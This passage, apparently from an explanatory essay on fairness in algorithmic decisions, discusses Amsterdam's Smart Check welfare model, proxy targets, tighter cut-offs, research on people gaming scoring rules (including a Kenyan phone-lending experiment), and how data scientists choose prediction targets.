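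The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern, so Smart Check hadn't simply copied their bias. It learned from the investigators' conclusions, which are a separate decision from the caseworkers' screening.

### Reweighting the past

The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each training case counted. Suppose there are 100 past cases from people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 from people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them with that label. The developer counts each of the 40 cases as 1.25 and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both sets add up to 50. Among the cases without the label, each Western case counts as 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25. In the weighted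 data, half of each group has the label, so inputs that stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting it.

On the same recent applications, this nearly removed the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew substantially. The disparity also widened for full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than others. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

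Reweighting does not identify which of the old labels were wrong. If investigators had been too harsh on non-Western applicants, it would offset some of that harshness on average but leave every mistaken label in place. If the groups' errors really did differ, it would push the model to miss some of those errors. Reweighting makes the groups equal in either case, so its success in the test is no evidence that the label had become a better measure.

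### What the live pilot found

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and its referrals were hardly more likely than theirs to turn up something worth investigating.

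Part of the explanation is that the training cases differ from ordinary applicants. The model was trained on cases in which the two labels were about equally common, so the starting odds were about 1 to 1. A score of 0.56 from that model means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of new applications deserve investigation, the starting odds are instead 0.07 to 0.93, or about 0.075 to 1. The same applicant's odds are then 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a chance of roughly 9%. This calculation assumes that the training cases otherwise resemble new applications, which they may not, but it shows why a cut-off that looked strict in the training data could flag far too many people in practice.

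Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, because with 1,600 applications, each group had few wrongly flagged people. The pilot also couldn't show whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers it replaced, because nobody measured the caseworkers' decisions during that time. Like the model, caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

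Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whose work it had also found to be biased. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last updated in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better judgement than staff among its advantages.

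Stopping was reasonable, since the model had not delivered the one benefit that might have justified its risks. The pilot is weaker evidence that no such model could work, because it tested a subjective label, a badly placed cut-off and a correction for nationality together, and its results cannot show how much each contributed to the failure.

### Fraud, or any inaccuracy

Fraud is hard to establish because it depends on what the claimant intended. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity* reports that the United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions instead used a target that seems more objective, whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, with differences by age, disability and other characteristics.

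It is easier to verify that a claim is inaccurate than that a case is "worth investigating", but inaccuracies include much more than fraud. Weerts describes the same risk in the Netherlands, where people whose first language isn't Dutch may make more mistakes on official forms. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom commit fraud. In the first group 30 people make honest mistakes, and in the second 80 do, perhaps because the second group's circumstances are harder to report.

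| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20 | 20 |
| Honest mistakes | 30 | 80 |
| Any inaccuracy | 50 | 100 |
| Honest mistakes among people flagged | 60% | 80% |

A model that detects every inaccuracy flags the second group twice as often, although fraud is equally common in both. It would make no errors on an accuracy test, because every person it flagged had an inaccurate claim.

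The broader target makes sense if the goal is to pay people the right amount, since an overpayment costs the same whatever caused it. The sensible response to a flag is then to help the claimant correct the form. The harm comes from using a model that predicts inaccuracies to decide whom to treat as a fraud suspect. Amsterdam's label had a similar ambiguity, because an investigation that ended in corrected paperwork could still count as worthwhile.

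### Interviewing applicants the company knows least about

In the patrol example, nobody could learn about South without sending an officer there. Similarly, an employer can learn about kinds of applicants it has seldom interviewed by interviewing some of them. Li and colleagues tested this using the records of the company described above. They trained their models on 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017, and simulated which of the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019 would have been interviewed.

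The researchers first trained a model on past decisions to predict whom recruiters would interview. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who did not, it ranked the first higher 77% of the time. But among the people who had interviews, its scores were almost unrelated to who got a job, and if anything slightly negatively related. A model can therefore predict these recruiters' choices accurately without helping the company find people it wants to hire.

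The second model, a standard supervised one, predicted who would be hired if interviewed. To compare it with the model of the recruiters' choices, the researchers used each to select a fixed share of the people who had actually been interviewed. The company had hired 17% to 20% of those selected only by the hiring model, compared with 5% to 8% of those selected only by the recruiter model.

The third model started with the same prediction and added a bonus for uncertainty:

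score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Estimates are less certain for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose Gita has an estimated chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and Hugo has 15% with an uncertainty of 6 points. The supervised model ranks Gita higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives Gita a score of 23.9 and Hugo 26.8, so Hugo gets the interview. The result goes into the training data, which makes the next estimate for an applicant like Hugo more certain and the bonus smaller. Both models updated their data after every 100 applicants, but only the exploring model selected applicants partly to improve its later estimates.

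| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models selected far more people whom the company would hire, but the supervised model cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model led to about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised model, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the period. The estimates over time are noisy, so the two models may have been equally good throughout.

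The exploring model had no instruction to increase diversity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it chose for interview fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' level. They also tried a supervised model with a quota that matched the make-up of the applicants in every batch of 100. Its hiring rate was only about 10%, probably because the quota forced it to pick a set number from each group whether or not the batch contained strong candidates.

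The hiring rates for the models are estimates because many of the people the models selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewees of kinds that recruiters rarely chose. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each interviewee counted as 20. As with the theatre graduates, this fails if recruiters used information outside the data to pick the best of them. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check for this. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the strict ones, who interviewed fewer people, should have ended up with better candidates. But their interviewees were no more likely to be hired than those of lenient recruiters.

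This makes the comparison with the recruiters fairly convincing, but it is still a simulation on old records. The models could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed, and the research has not yet tested the method live at a company. Hiring is another of the company's own decisions. Interviewers graded candidates partly on "cultural fit", and a bias at that stage would affect all three rows of the table. Performance ratings would measure the goal more directly, but only 296 people in the training data had them, and managers' ratings can be biased too.

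Exploration is easier to defend in hiring than in policing or welfare. An employer that interviews someone to learn more gives that person an opportunity. An agency that investigates a benefit claimant for the same reason burdens the claimant, which is a reason to keep such checks few, random and light.

Exploring does not guarantee any group a share of the places, either. In further simulations, Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed at interview. The exploring model soon interviewed many more of them, while the supervised model adjusted slowly because it had interviewed so few. When the researchers instead made a minority group less likely to succeed, the exploring model selected far fewer of them.

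## What happens when the metric is optimised hard or gamed

Even if nobody else changes their behaviour, an organisation can shift favourable decisions from one group to another by relying more heavily on a success metric. It can do this by using the metric to select a smaller share of people, or by building a model that predicts the target more closely. Once people learn what raises a score, some will also try to raise their own, and some can do this more easily than others.

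### Tighter cut-offs

In the earlier example, need follows the same bell curve in groups A and B, but the proxy is 0.3 standard deviations too low for everyone in group B. As the cut-off gets tighter, group B's selection rate becomes a smaller fraction of group A's.

| Share of A selected | Share of B selected | B's rate divided by A's | Selected per 100,000 people, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7% | 0.63 | 20,000 and 12,700 |
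| 3% | 1.5% | 0.49 | 3,000 and 1,460 |
| 0.1% | 0.035% | 0.35 | 100 and 35 |

The measurement error is the same in every row. The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out faster further from the average. At a cut-off t standard deviations above group A's average, there are e^(−0.3t − 0.045) people from group B for each person from group A. That is 0.74 at the loosest cut-off in the table and 0.38 at the tightest. An employer that goes from five applicants per job to a thousand moves from the top row to the bottom row without changing its model.

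The number of people affected falls at the same time. Per 100,000 people, group B gets 7,300 fewer places than group A in the top row and 65 fewer in the bottom row, so a very selective programme can have the worst ratio but do the least total harm.

If the proxy is 0.3 standard deviations too high for group B, an agency that investigates 20% of group A will investigate about 1.5 times that share of group B. If the agency investigates only 0.1% of group A, it will investigate 2.6 times that share of group B.

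These figures assume that the groups have the same average need and the same spread, that the error is the same for everyone in group B, that one cut-off applies to both groups, and that need follows a bell curve even among the most extreme cases. The last assumption often fails for amounts of money. If the share of people above any value is instead 1 divided by the square of that value, very high values are much more common than under a bell curve. A fixed shortfall of 0.3 units then matters less at the top, and the ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.98 as the cut-off tightens from 20% to 0.1%. If the proxy instead misses a fifth of group B's need, the ratio is 0.64 at every cut-off.

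A difference in spread can reverse the result. If group B's readings were also 20% more spread out, the three cut-offs would select 17.1%, 3.5% and 0.24% of group B, so the two tighter cut-offs would favour group B. If the extra spread came from noise, many of those people would be selected only because an error raised their reading, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. An organisation that plans to tighten its cut-off therefore has to look at its own data near the new cut-off.

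### More inputs, worse decisions

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove that adding inputs to a model can make it worse when its target is a proxy. Developers commonly include every input they have because they assume that useful ones will help and useless ones will do no harm.

Let G be the outcome the organisation cares about, such as offending, and let Y be the target, such as arrest. A simple model uses the inputs X, and a full model also uses Z:

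Simple prediction: Ŷ_X = E[Y | X]

Full prediction: Ŷ_XZ = E[Y | X, Z]

Both models predict Y, but the theorem compares how far their predictions are from G. The full model's average squared error minus the simple model's is

E[(Ŷ_XZ − G)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − G)²] = (E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]) − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, G | X)]

The bracket on the right measures how much Z improves the prediction of the target. It is never negative, and here it counts against the full model. The covariance is positive if Z moves predictions in the right direction, meaning that among people with the same X, those with higher full predictions also tend to have a higher G. If the covariance is zero or negative on average, the simple model is closer to the goal, unless the two models make identical predictions.

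An extra input helps only if the goal moves in the same direction as the prediction and more than half as far, so an input can do harm even when it carries some information about the goal. Suppose Z raises half the predictions by one point and lowers the other half by one point, which makes the bracket equal to 1. If G moves by 0.7 points in the same direction, the error changes by 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4, so Z helps. If G moves by only 0.3 points, the error grows by 0.4.

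A corollary gives a simpler test for a single input Z that is added to the prediction with a fixed weight c, so that Ŷ_XZ = f(X) + cZ. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z's average correlation with the goal is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the target. The developer can calculate the correlation with the target from the training data, but usually has to make an assumption about the correlation with the goal.

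*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that adding the extra information Z cannot increase the error if the target equals the goal plus random noise that is unrelated to any of the inputs. The noise shifts the predictions of the models with and without Z by the same constant, and apart from that constant both models predict the goal itself. Typing errors in hospital bills might meet this condition, but costs that are too low for one group do not meet it if any input is related to membership of that group.

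### Neighbourhoods and arrests

The corollary's warning about inputs can apply to where a person lives. Suppose two districts have 1,000 people each. In both, 500 people have a 90% chance of committing an offence in any year, and the other 500 have a 10% chance. Nobody commits more than one a year. An offence leads to an arrest 80% of the time in the heavily policed district and 20% of the time in the lightly policed one.

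| District | Record last year | People | Offend next year | Arrested next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | No arrest | 600 | 28.7% | 22.9% |
| Heavily policed | Arrest | 400 | 82% | 65.6% |
| Lightly policed | No arrest | 900 | 46.4% | 9.3% |
| Lightly policed | Arrest | 100 | 82% | 16.4% |

A year without an arrest is better evidence of good behaviour where most offences lead to an arrest. People with clean records therefore offend less often in the heavily policed district than in the lightly policed one, but police arrest them more often. A model that predicts arrests from both record and district gives someone with a clean record in the heavily policed district a score of 22.9%, and someone with an arrest in the lightly policed district only 16.4%, although the second person is almost three times as likely to offend.

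Without the district, the model gives everyone with a clean record 14.7% and everyone with an arrest 55.8%. It predicts arrests less accurately but puts these two people in the right order.

The example assumes that the districts have the same mix of people. If residents of the heavily policed district really offended much more, the district could be worth including as a predictor. In simulated data, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel found that leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of behaviour only when its link with behaviour was weak.

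They also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests made in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted new arrests from age and the number of past arrests, and the full model added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows who really went on to offend, the researchers simulated it with the formula

P(offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

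where Z is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 elsewhere, and logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if Z is 0. If ρ is −0.5, the chance is 31% in a heavily policed area. The simple model ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the full model did so when ρ was sufficiently positive. The right choice of inputs therefore depends on a number that arrest records cannot reveal.

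The second case study used the synthetic version of the care-programme data, which does include a measure of health. The researchers compared two models that predicted cost. The full model had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the simple model had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size the researchers tried, the simple model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

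The researchers removed past spending and demographic details together, so the comparison does not separate the harm done by each. It does show that a health system that can only train its model to predict cost can make better choices by giving the model less information. The theorem concerns squared error, but a care programme needs a good ranking, so it is useful that both case studies tested rankings.

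As with other faulty targets, a developer cannot tell from accuracy figures that a metric is being gamed or optimised too hard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) claims more broadly that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation of a proxy becomes harmful.

### Unequal costs of raising a score

So far we have assumed that people's data stay the same whatever the model rewards. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study what happens when applicants can change their data. Their main example is the SAT, an American university entrance test for which families can buy coaching. An institution announces a rule, and applicants then decide whether to raise their scores to meet it. Everyone values a place equally, but raising a score is harder for group B than for group A. It may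 take them more money, time or information, or the same expense may be harder for a poorer family to bear.

Suppose an applicant with a natural score of 60 or more is qualified, and a place is worth 1. Each extra point costs 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B. Nobody pays more than the place is worth, so applicants in group A will add at most 20 points and applicants in group B at most 10.

| Cut-off | Lowest natural score admitted, A | Lowest natural score admitted, B | Mistakes |
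|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 | Admits unqualified people in A (50 to 59) |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | Admits unqualified people in A (55 to 59), rejects qualified people in B (60 to 64) |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | Rejects qualified people in B (60 to 69) |

A cut-off of 80 would be perfect for group A alone, and 70 would be perfect for group B alone. With one rule for both, the university has to choose a cut-off between 70 and 80. Every mistake then either admits an unqualified person from group A or rejects a qualified person from group B. Hu and colleagues prove this for rules that use one score, whenever costs are higher for group B. They extend the result to rules with several inputs if costs rise in a straight line.

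All three cut-offs in the table make mistakes over a range of ten points. If natural scores are spread evenly and the groups are the same size, a university that minds both kinds of mistake equally therefore has no reason to prefer one. But each further point gained through coaching probably costs more than the last. If so, and if group B's costs are a fixed multiple of group A's, the strictest cut-off makes the fewest mistakes, and all of them are in group B.

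Subsidising coaching for group B can reduce these mistakes, but Hu and colleagues found cases in which a subsidy leaves both groups worse off. Suppose the university above cares most about not rejecting qualified people, so it uses a cut-off of 70. It then pays a third of group B's coaching costs, which lets people in that group add up to 15 points. The university can then raise the cut-off to 75 without rejecting anyone qualified.

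The university gains, because it admits fewer unqualified people from group A. But someone in group B with a natural score of 65 used to pay 0.50 to add five points and now pays 0.67 to add ten, and someone with a natural score of 72 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.20. Qualified people in group A also pay more. Nobody new from group B gets in. The subsidy would have helped group B if the university had kept its cut-off at 70.

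### Who pays for a defence against gaming

Institutions often respond to gaming by demanding a higher score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures how this affects people who already deserved a favourable decision. Its "social burden" is the average amount of effort or money a qualified person would need to spend to be accepted.

In the coaching example, suppose qualified people's natural scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100. Raising the cut-off from 70 to 80 increases the burden from about 0.06 to 0.25 in group A and from about 0.13 to 0.50 in group B. The difference between the groups also quadruples. In general, if group B's costs are κ times group A's and qualified people in the two groups have the same scores, then

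burden for B − burden for A = (κ − 1) × burden for A

A stricter rule that raises group A's burden therefore also raises the difference in burden between the groups. Milli and colleagues prove that when an institution guards against gaming and so becomes more accurate than it was under its ordinary rule, the burden on qualified people always increases. Even when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, the difference can grow if qualified people in one group tend to start with lower scores.

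They found that pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, which they placed on a scale from 0 to 100. Among people who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than White borrowers. Lenders typically require a score of about 58 for their best rates. At that cut-off, a reliable borrower with a score of 50 needs 8 more points, and one with a score of 60 needs none. At a cut-off of 63, they need 13 and 3, so the difference in points needed grows from 8 to 10.

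The scores and repayments in this case study are real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise a score and did not observe anyone trying to raise one. More direct evidence that people respond unequally comes from American universities. Milli and colleagues cite research on policies that give new parents an extra year to earn tenure, a permanent post. When universities offered this to both men and women, the gap between men's and women's tenure rates widened. The suggested explanation is that men had more time for research during the extra year.

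*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that a group need not be worse off because its members find it harder to inflate their scores. If an institution can use a separate rule for each group, it can judge that group more accurately, since fewer of its members can inflate their scores. In the coaching example, cut-offs of 80 for group A and 70 for group B would make no mistakes. But institutions can seldom apply different cut-offs by race or sex, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the objection has limited practical force. The 2020 paper also suggests that a high burden may reflect inputs that describe people's qualifications badly. That is plausible for the credit scores, which differed between reliable borrowers in different groups before anyone tried to game the system.

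Both models also assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) warns that conclusions from such models can be fragile, because stable outcomes may exist only if every person behaves this way. It cites a field experiment in Kenya where people's responses were much less orderly.

### Paying Kenyans to use their phones differently

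Digital lenders in Kenya base their lending decisions partly on how applicants use their phones. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. One fraudster spent months testing a lender's system with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these lenders and tested it on 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The app recorded calls, texts, battery use and other behaviour, and paid participants weekly.

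The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, payment did not depend on behaviour, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the participant as having a high income, being intelligent, or having some other characteristic.

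People could change some behaviours far more easily than others. The estimates imply that paying a typical person an extra cent per text leads them to send about 29 more texts a week, while an extra cent per outgoing call leads to about two more calls. Almost nobody could change the average length of their calls. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier to change their behaviour. Most of the variation between people had other causes, which the researchers did not observe. People at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

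For the final stage, the researchers compared two ways of building the rule. They fitted a standard model to behaviour in the control weeks, and chose the weights of a "robust" model by predicting how people would behave once the rule was in force. In the simplest case, a payment of β per action changes the behaviour by β/c, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text, because texts are easy to manipulate. It deducted another 0.12 cents for each evening text.

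The researchers also randomly varied what participants knew. Some saw only the characteristic the app was trying to guess, while others saw the formula and could use sliders to work out what different behaviour would earn them. Nobody received a secret version of a challenge after seeing its formula (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix). The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged across characteristics.

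| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate. Switching to the robust rule at the same time reduced that loss to 9%. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance when all the characteristics are pooled, but it could easily be due to chance for income alone.

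Keeping the formula secret worked mainly because people guessed it badly. When they did not know it, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that lowered their payment, whereas 75% went in the direction that raised it when they knew the formula. Most of the individual changes were too small or too variable to distinguish from chance, which supports the warning about models that assume people respond perfectly.

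When the formulas were disclosed, participants earned an average of $3.96 a week under the standard rules and $3.54 under the robust ones. Gaming therefore probably benefited participants at the expense of whoever was paying, and those who could change their behaviour most easily had the most to gain. The error figures cover all participants together, so they do not show whether gaming moved money from one social group to another.

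The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people will respond to a published formula within a week. It is weaker evidence about how much accuracy a lender would lose, because a real lender has more data and larger sums at stake. In the experiment, the prizes went to people who behaved as if they had high incomes, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

### Why retraining may not catch up

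Companies often keep their formula secret and retrain the model whenever its performance drops. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, and the most informative one was also the easiest to manipulate. Half of the simulated people could manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest.

| Rule | Average squared error on training data | Average squared error in use |
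|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule relies on the informative behaviour, so people inflate it. The retrained rule then gives that behaviour little weight, so people stop inflating it, and it becomes informative again for the next round of training. The rules keep alternating in this way. A developer who judged rules by the middle column would always choose a standard rule over the only one that works.

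The researchers chose these numbers to show how bad the results can get. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse again. It got only slightly worse for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

### When institutions report their own numbers

Officials, schools and companies also respond to metrics, and can sometimes change many people's records at once. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, describes examples from Colombia and Indonesia. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula that decided which households qualified for social programmes, the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. When a census in Indonesia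 added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

The cases differed in who benefited. The Indonesian households acted for themselves. In Colombia, households benefited if their officials were willing to alter their records, and an equally poor household in a more honest district could lose its place.

Insurers can game diagnoses in a similar way in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, pays an insurer more for members whose records show more serious illness, so that sick people are worth insuring. Suppose an additional diagnosis raises the payment for a member by $3,000 a year. The insurer receives that money when a doctor discovers untreated heart failure, and also when a reviewer searches old notes and records a condition that nobody will treat.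 Taxpayers fund both payments, but the member benefits only from the first diagnosis.

A care programme that ranks patients by their number of chronic conditions can favour those whose insurers record more diagnoses. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but doctors for the first patient's insurer record five conditions and doctors for the second's record four. The programme ranks the first patient higher because of the insurer's record-keeping. A target that measures groups fairly today can become biased if one group's institutions have more reason, or more staff, to inflate it.

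### Improvement or gaming

A response to a metric is a real improvement if it improves the outcome the metric stands for as well as the score. Suppose two borrowers each have an 8% chance of defaulting, and each raises their credit score by ten points. One does so by paying off a debt, which lowers the chance to 6%. The other opens an account and never uses it, and the chance stays at 8%. Milli and colleagues note that reliable borrowers open accounts just to improve their scores, which takes effort and gives the lender no new information.

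Organisations can encourage improvement by choosing inputs that affect the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn. Choosing such inputs requires knowing what causes the outcome, which prediction alone does not reveal. The same action can also combine gaming with real improvement. Hu and colleagues treat test coaching as raising scores without making students better prepared, but they acknowledge that coaching courses also teach some of the material.

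A lender can check whether people who reach a given score after the rule becomes known repay as often as people with that score did before. If they do, the higher scores reflect real improvement. If they repay less often, the higher scores were at least partly inflated. The check has to allow for changes in the economy, and it covers only people who received loans.

Real improvement can still widen the gap between groups. Paying off a debt is easier for people who earn more, and Milli and colleagues point to the persistent difference in pay between Black and White Americans. A lender who wants only to be repaid may accept that result, since the borrowers who paid off their debts are safer. A scholarship fund looking for talented students has a stronger reason to discount gains from paid coaching, even if the coaching taught applicants something.

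Gaming a metric can also reveal something useful about the person doing it. In the Kenyan researchers' model, the robust rule gives more weight to an easily manipulated behaviour if the people best able to manipulate it are the ones the organisation wants. An agency that hires people to promote websites might reasonably favour an applicant who has pushed their own page up the search results. But if wealth makes a metric easier to manipulate, the same adjustment would favour wealthy people wherever wealth predicts the target.

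Gaming sometimes corrects an unfair measure. Milli and colleagues describe an employer who treats grammatical mistakes in job applications as a sign of carelessness. This is misleading for people writing in a second language, so qualified applicants among them look worse than they are. If all applicants use a language model to correct their grammar, second-language writers no longer lose places because of their mistakes, but the employer also loses a clue about how careful the native speakers are.

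The benefit of writing a résumé with a language model depends on who uses one and how the employer scores the result. Suppose the employer screens résumés with a language model that adds five points to any résumé written in a language model's style. If 60% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B submit résumés in that style, group A gains an average of 3 points and group B gains 1.5, although nobody has become better qualified. The advantage would disappear if everyone used the tool, but until then the employer would favour applicants who had heard about it first or could afford a better version.

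## How organisations arrive at the targets they use

Somebody at each of these organisations chose what the model would predict, but outsiders rarely see how. For Passi and Barocas' study, one of the two worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. The study follows a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp.

### From a good lead to a credit score

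CarCorp collects the details of people who need a car loan but have poor credit or a short credit history, and sells those details to car dealers as "leads". These people struggle to find a lender, so the favourable decision for them is that CarCorp sells their details to a dealer. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance, so the first target was each dealer's decision, and the model's task was to match people with dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, because they had little to gain by it. The data scientists advised the company to collect more of these decisions, and meanwhile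 everyone looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

The team turned to credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Market research and industry lore suggested that dealers were much more likely to finance someone with a score above 500, so the team made the new target whether a person's score exceeded 500. This meant they didn't have to reconcile most of the ranges, but many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of the cutoff. For these people, the best models did only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax statistics by postcode did not help, and the team could not tell whether commercial data would help without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

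The change of target would have changed who reached a dealer. Suppose Ivan has a credit score of 480 and Jana has 520. One dealer has often financed people like Ivan, but dealers have usually turned down people like Jana. A model of dealers' decisions favours Ivan, while a model of credit scores favours Jana and excludes Ivan. Passi and Barocas point out that the first target gives more people a chance of a loan, while the second might lead dealers to consider people they used to overlook. The staff changed the target because they lacked data for the first one, and they did not discuss the choice in these terms.

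### Five criteria

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen targets. "Bricolage" is a French word for making do with whatever is at hand. The interviewees weighed five criteria:

- Validity: how well the target captures what the team wants to measure.
- Predictability: how accurately a model can predict the target. One interviewee continued with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7.
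- Simplicity: how easily the team can explain and maintain the model. A company that scored school essays dropped a design with several targets because it made the software less reliable.
- Portability: whether the target works in other places. A team in veterinary medicine used coarse health records so that its model would work across clinics.
- Resources: what the target costs in money, time and data. A developer of mathematics software did not want to give pupils extra tests, because these would take up lesson time.

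Several interviewees had a fixed minimum for predictability but were flexible about validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because a single number can express predictability, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. A team under pressure can therefore lower its standard for validity a little with each revision, without anyone deciding to. Guerdan and colleagues call this "standard erosion" and found signs of it in several projects.

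### Five ways to change the problem

When a target fell short on one of these criteria, the data scientists changed it in one of five ways.

"Piggybacking" means copying a target or metric from earlier work. The essay-scoring company adopted the most prominent metric in its field, quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human graders and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Its model almost never gave the top score of six. One likely reason is that predicting a middling score avoids the largest penalties. Some students wrote as many as 60 drafts trying to get a six, and the company switched to a metric that gave them some chance of getting one.

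"Composing" combines several outcomes. One interviewee wanted to measure students' work ethic and defined it as the difference between their actual school grades and the grades that their test scores predicted. A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 3.1 would score −0.3. Students with low work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework, which gives the measure some support. But a student would also look lazier if paid test coaching raised their predicted grades or an evening job lowered their actual grades.

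"Bridging" means using an outcome that is easy to measure in place of one that is hard to measure, and checking the substitute wherever both are available. The mathematics software developer needed to know which pupils were poor readers but had reading test results from only a few schools. The team used pupils' performance in an early lesson instead, after checking that it predicted the test results they had. This works for other schools only if performance in the lesson reflects reading ability equally well there.

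"Refining" means adjusting the definition of a target. For example, a data scientist and a vet wrote a rule to decide which animals in a database had a given disease. They read the clinical notes of cases the rule had got wrong, changed the rule and tried again, 20 to 30 times, and stopped when about 10% of the labels were still wrong. That may not be good enough if the errors are concentrated in one group.

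"Swapping" replaces one outcome with another, as CarCorp did.

### Swapping to an easier target

One health researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. It proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was closely related to blood tests already in the data. The model used those tests as inputs, and they were so close to the definition of the new target that it was unclear whether the model had learned anything useful. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method.

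An invented example shows how this swap could affect groups differently, though Guerdan and colleagues do not report that it did. A clinic has 90 places in a programme to prevent complications of diabetes. Its patients fall into two groups of equal size, A and B. In each group, 100 people will develop heart disease and another 100 will develop kidney disease. Heart disease puts people in hospital, so the records include every case. Kidney disease appears in the records only after a blood test, and doctors test everyone in group A who has it but only half of those in group B.

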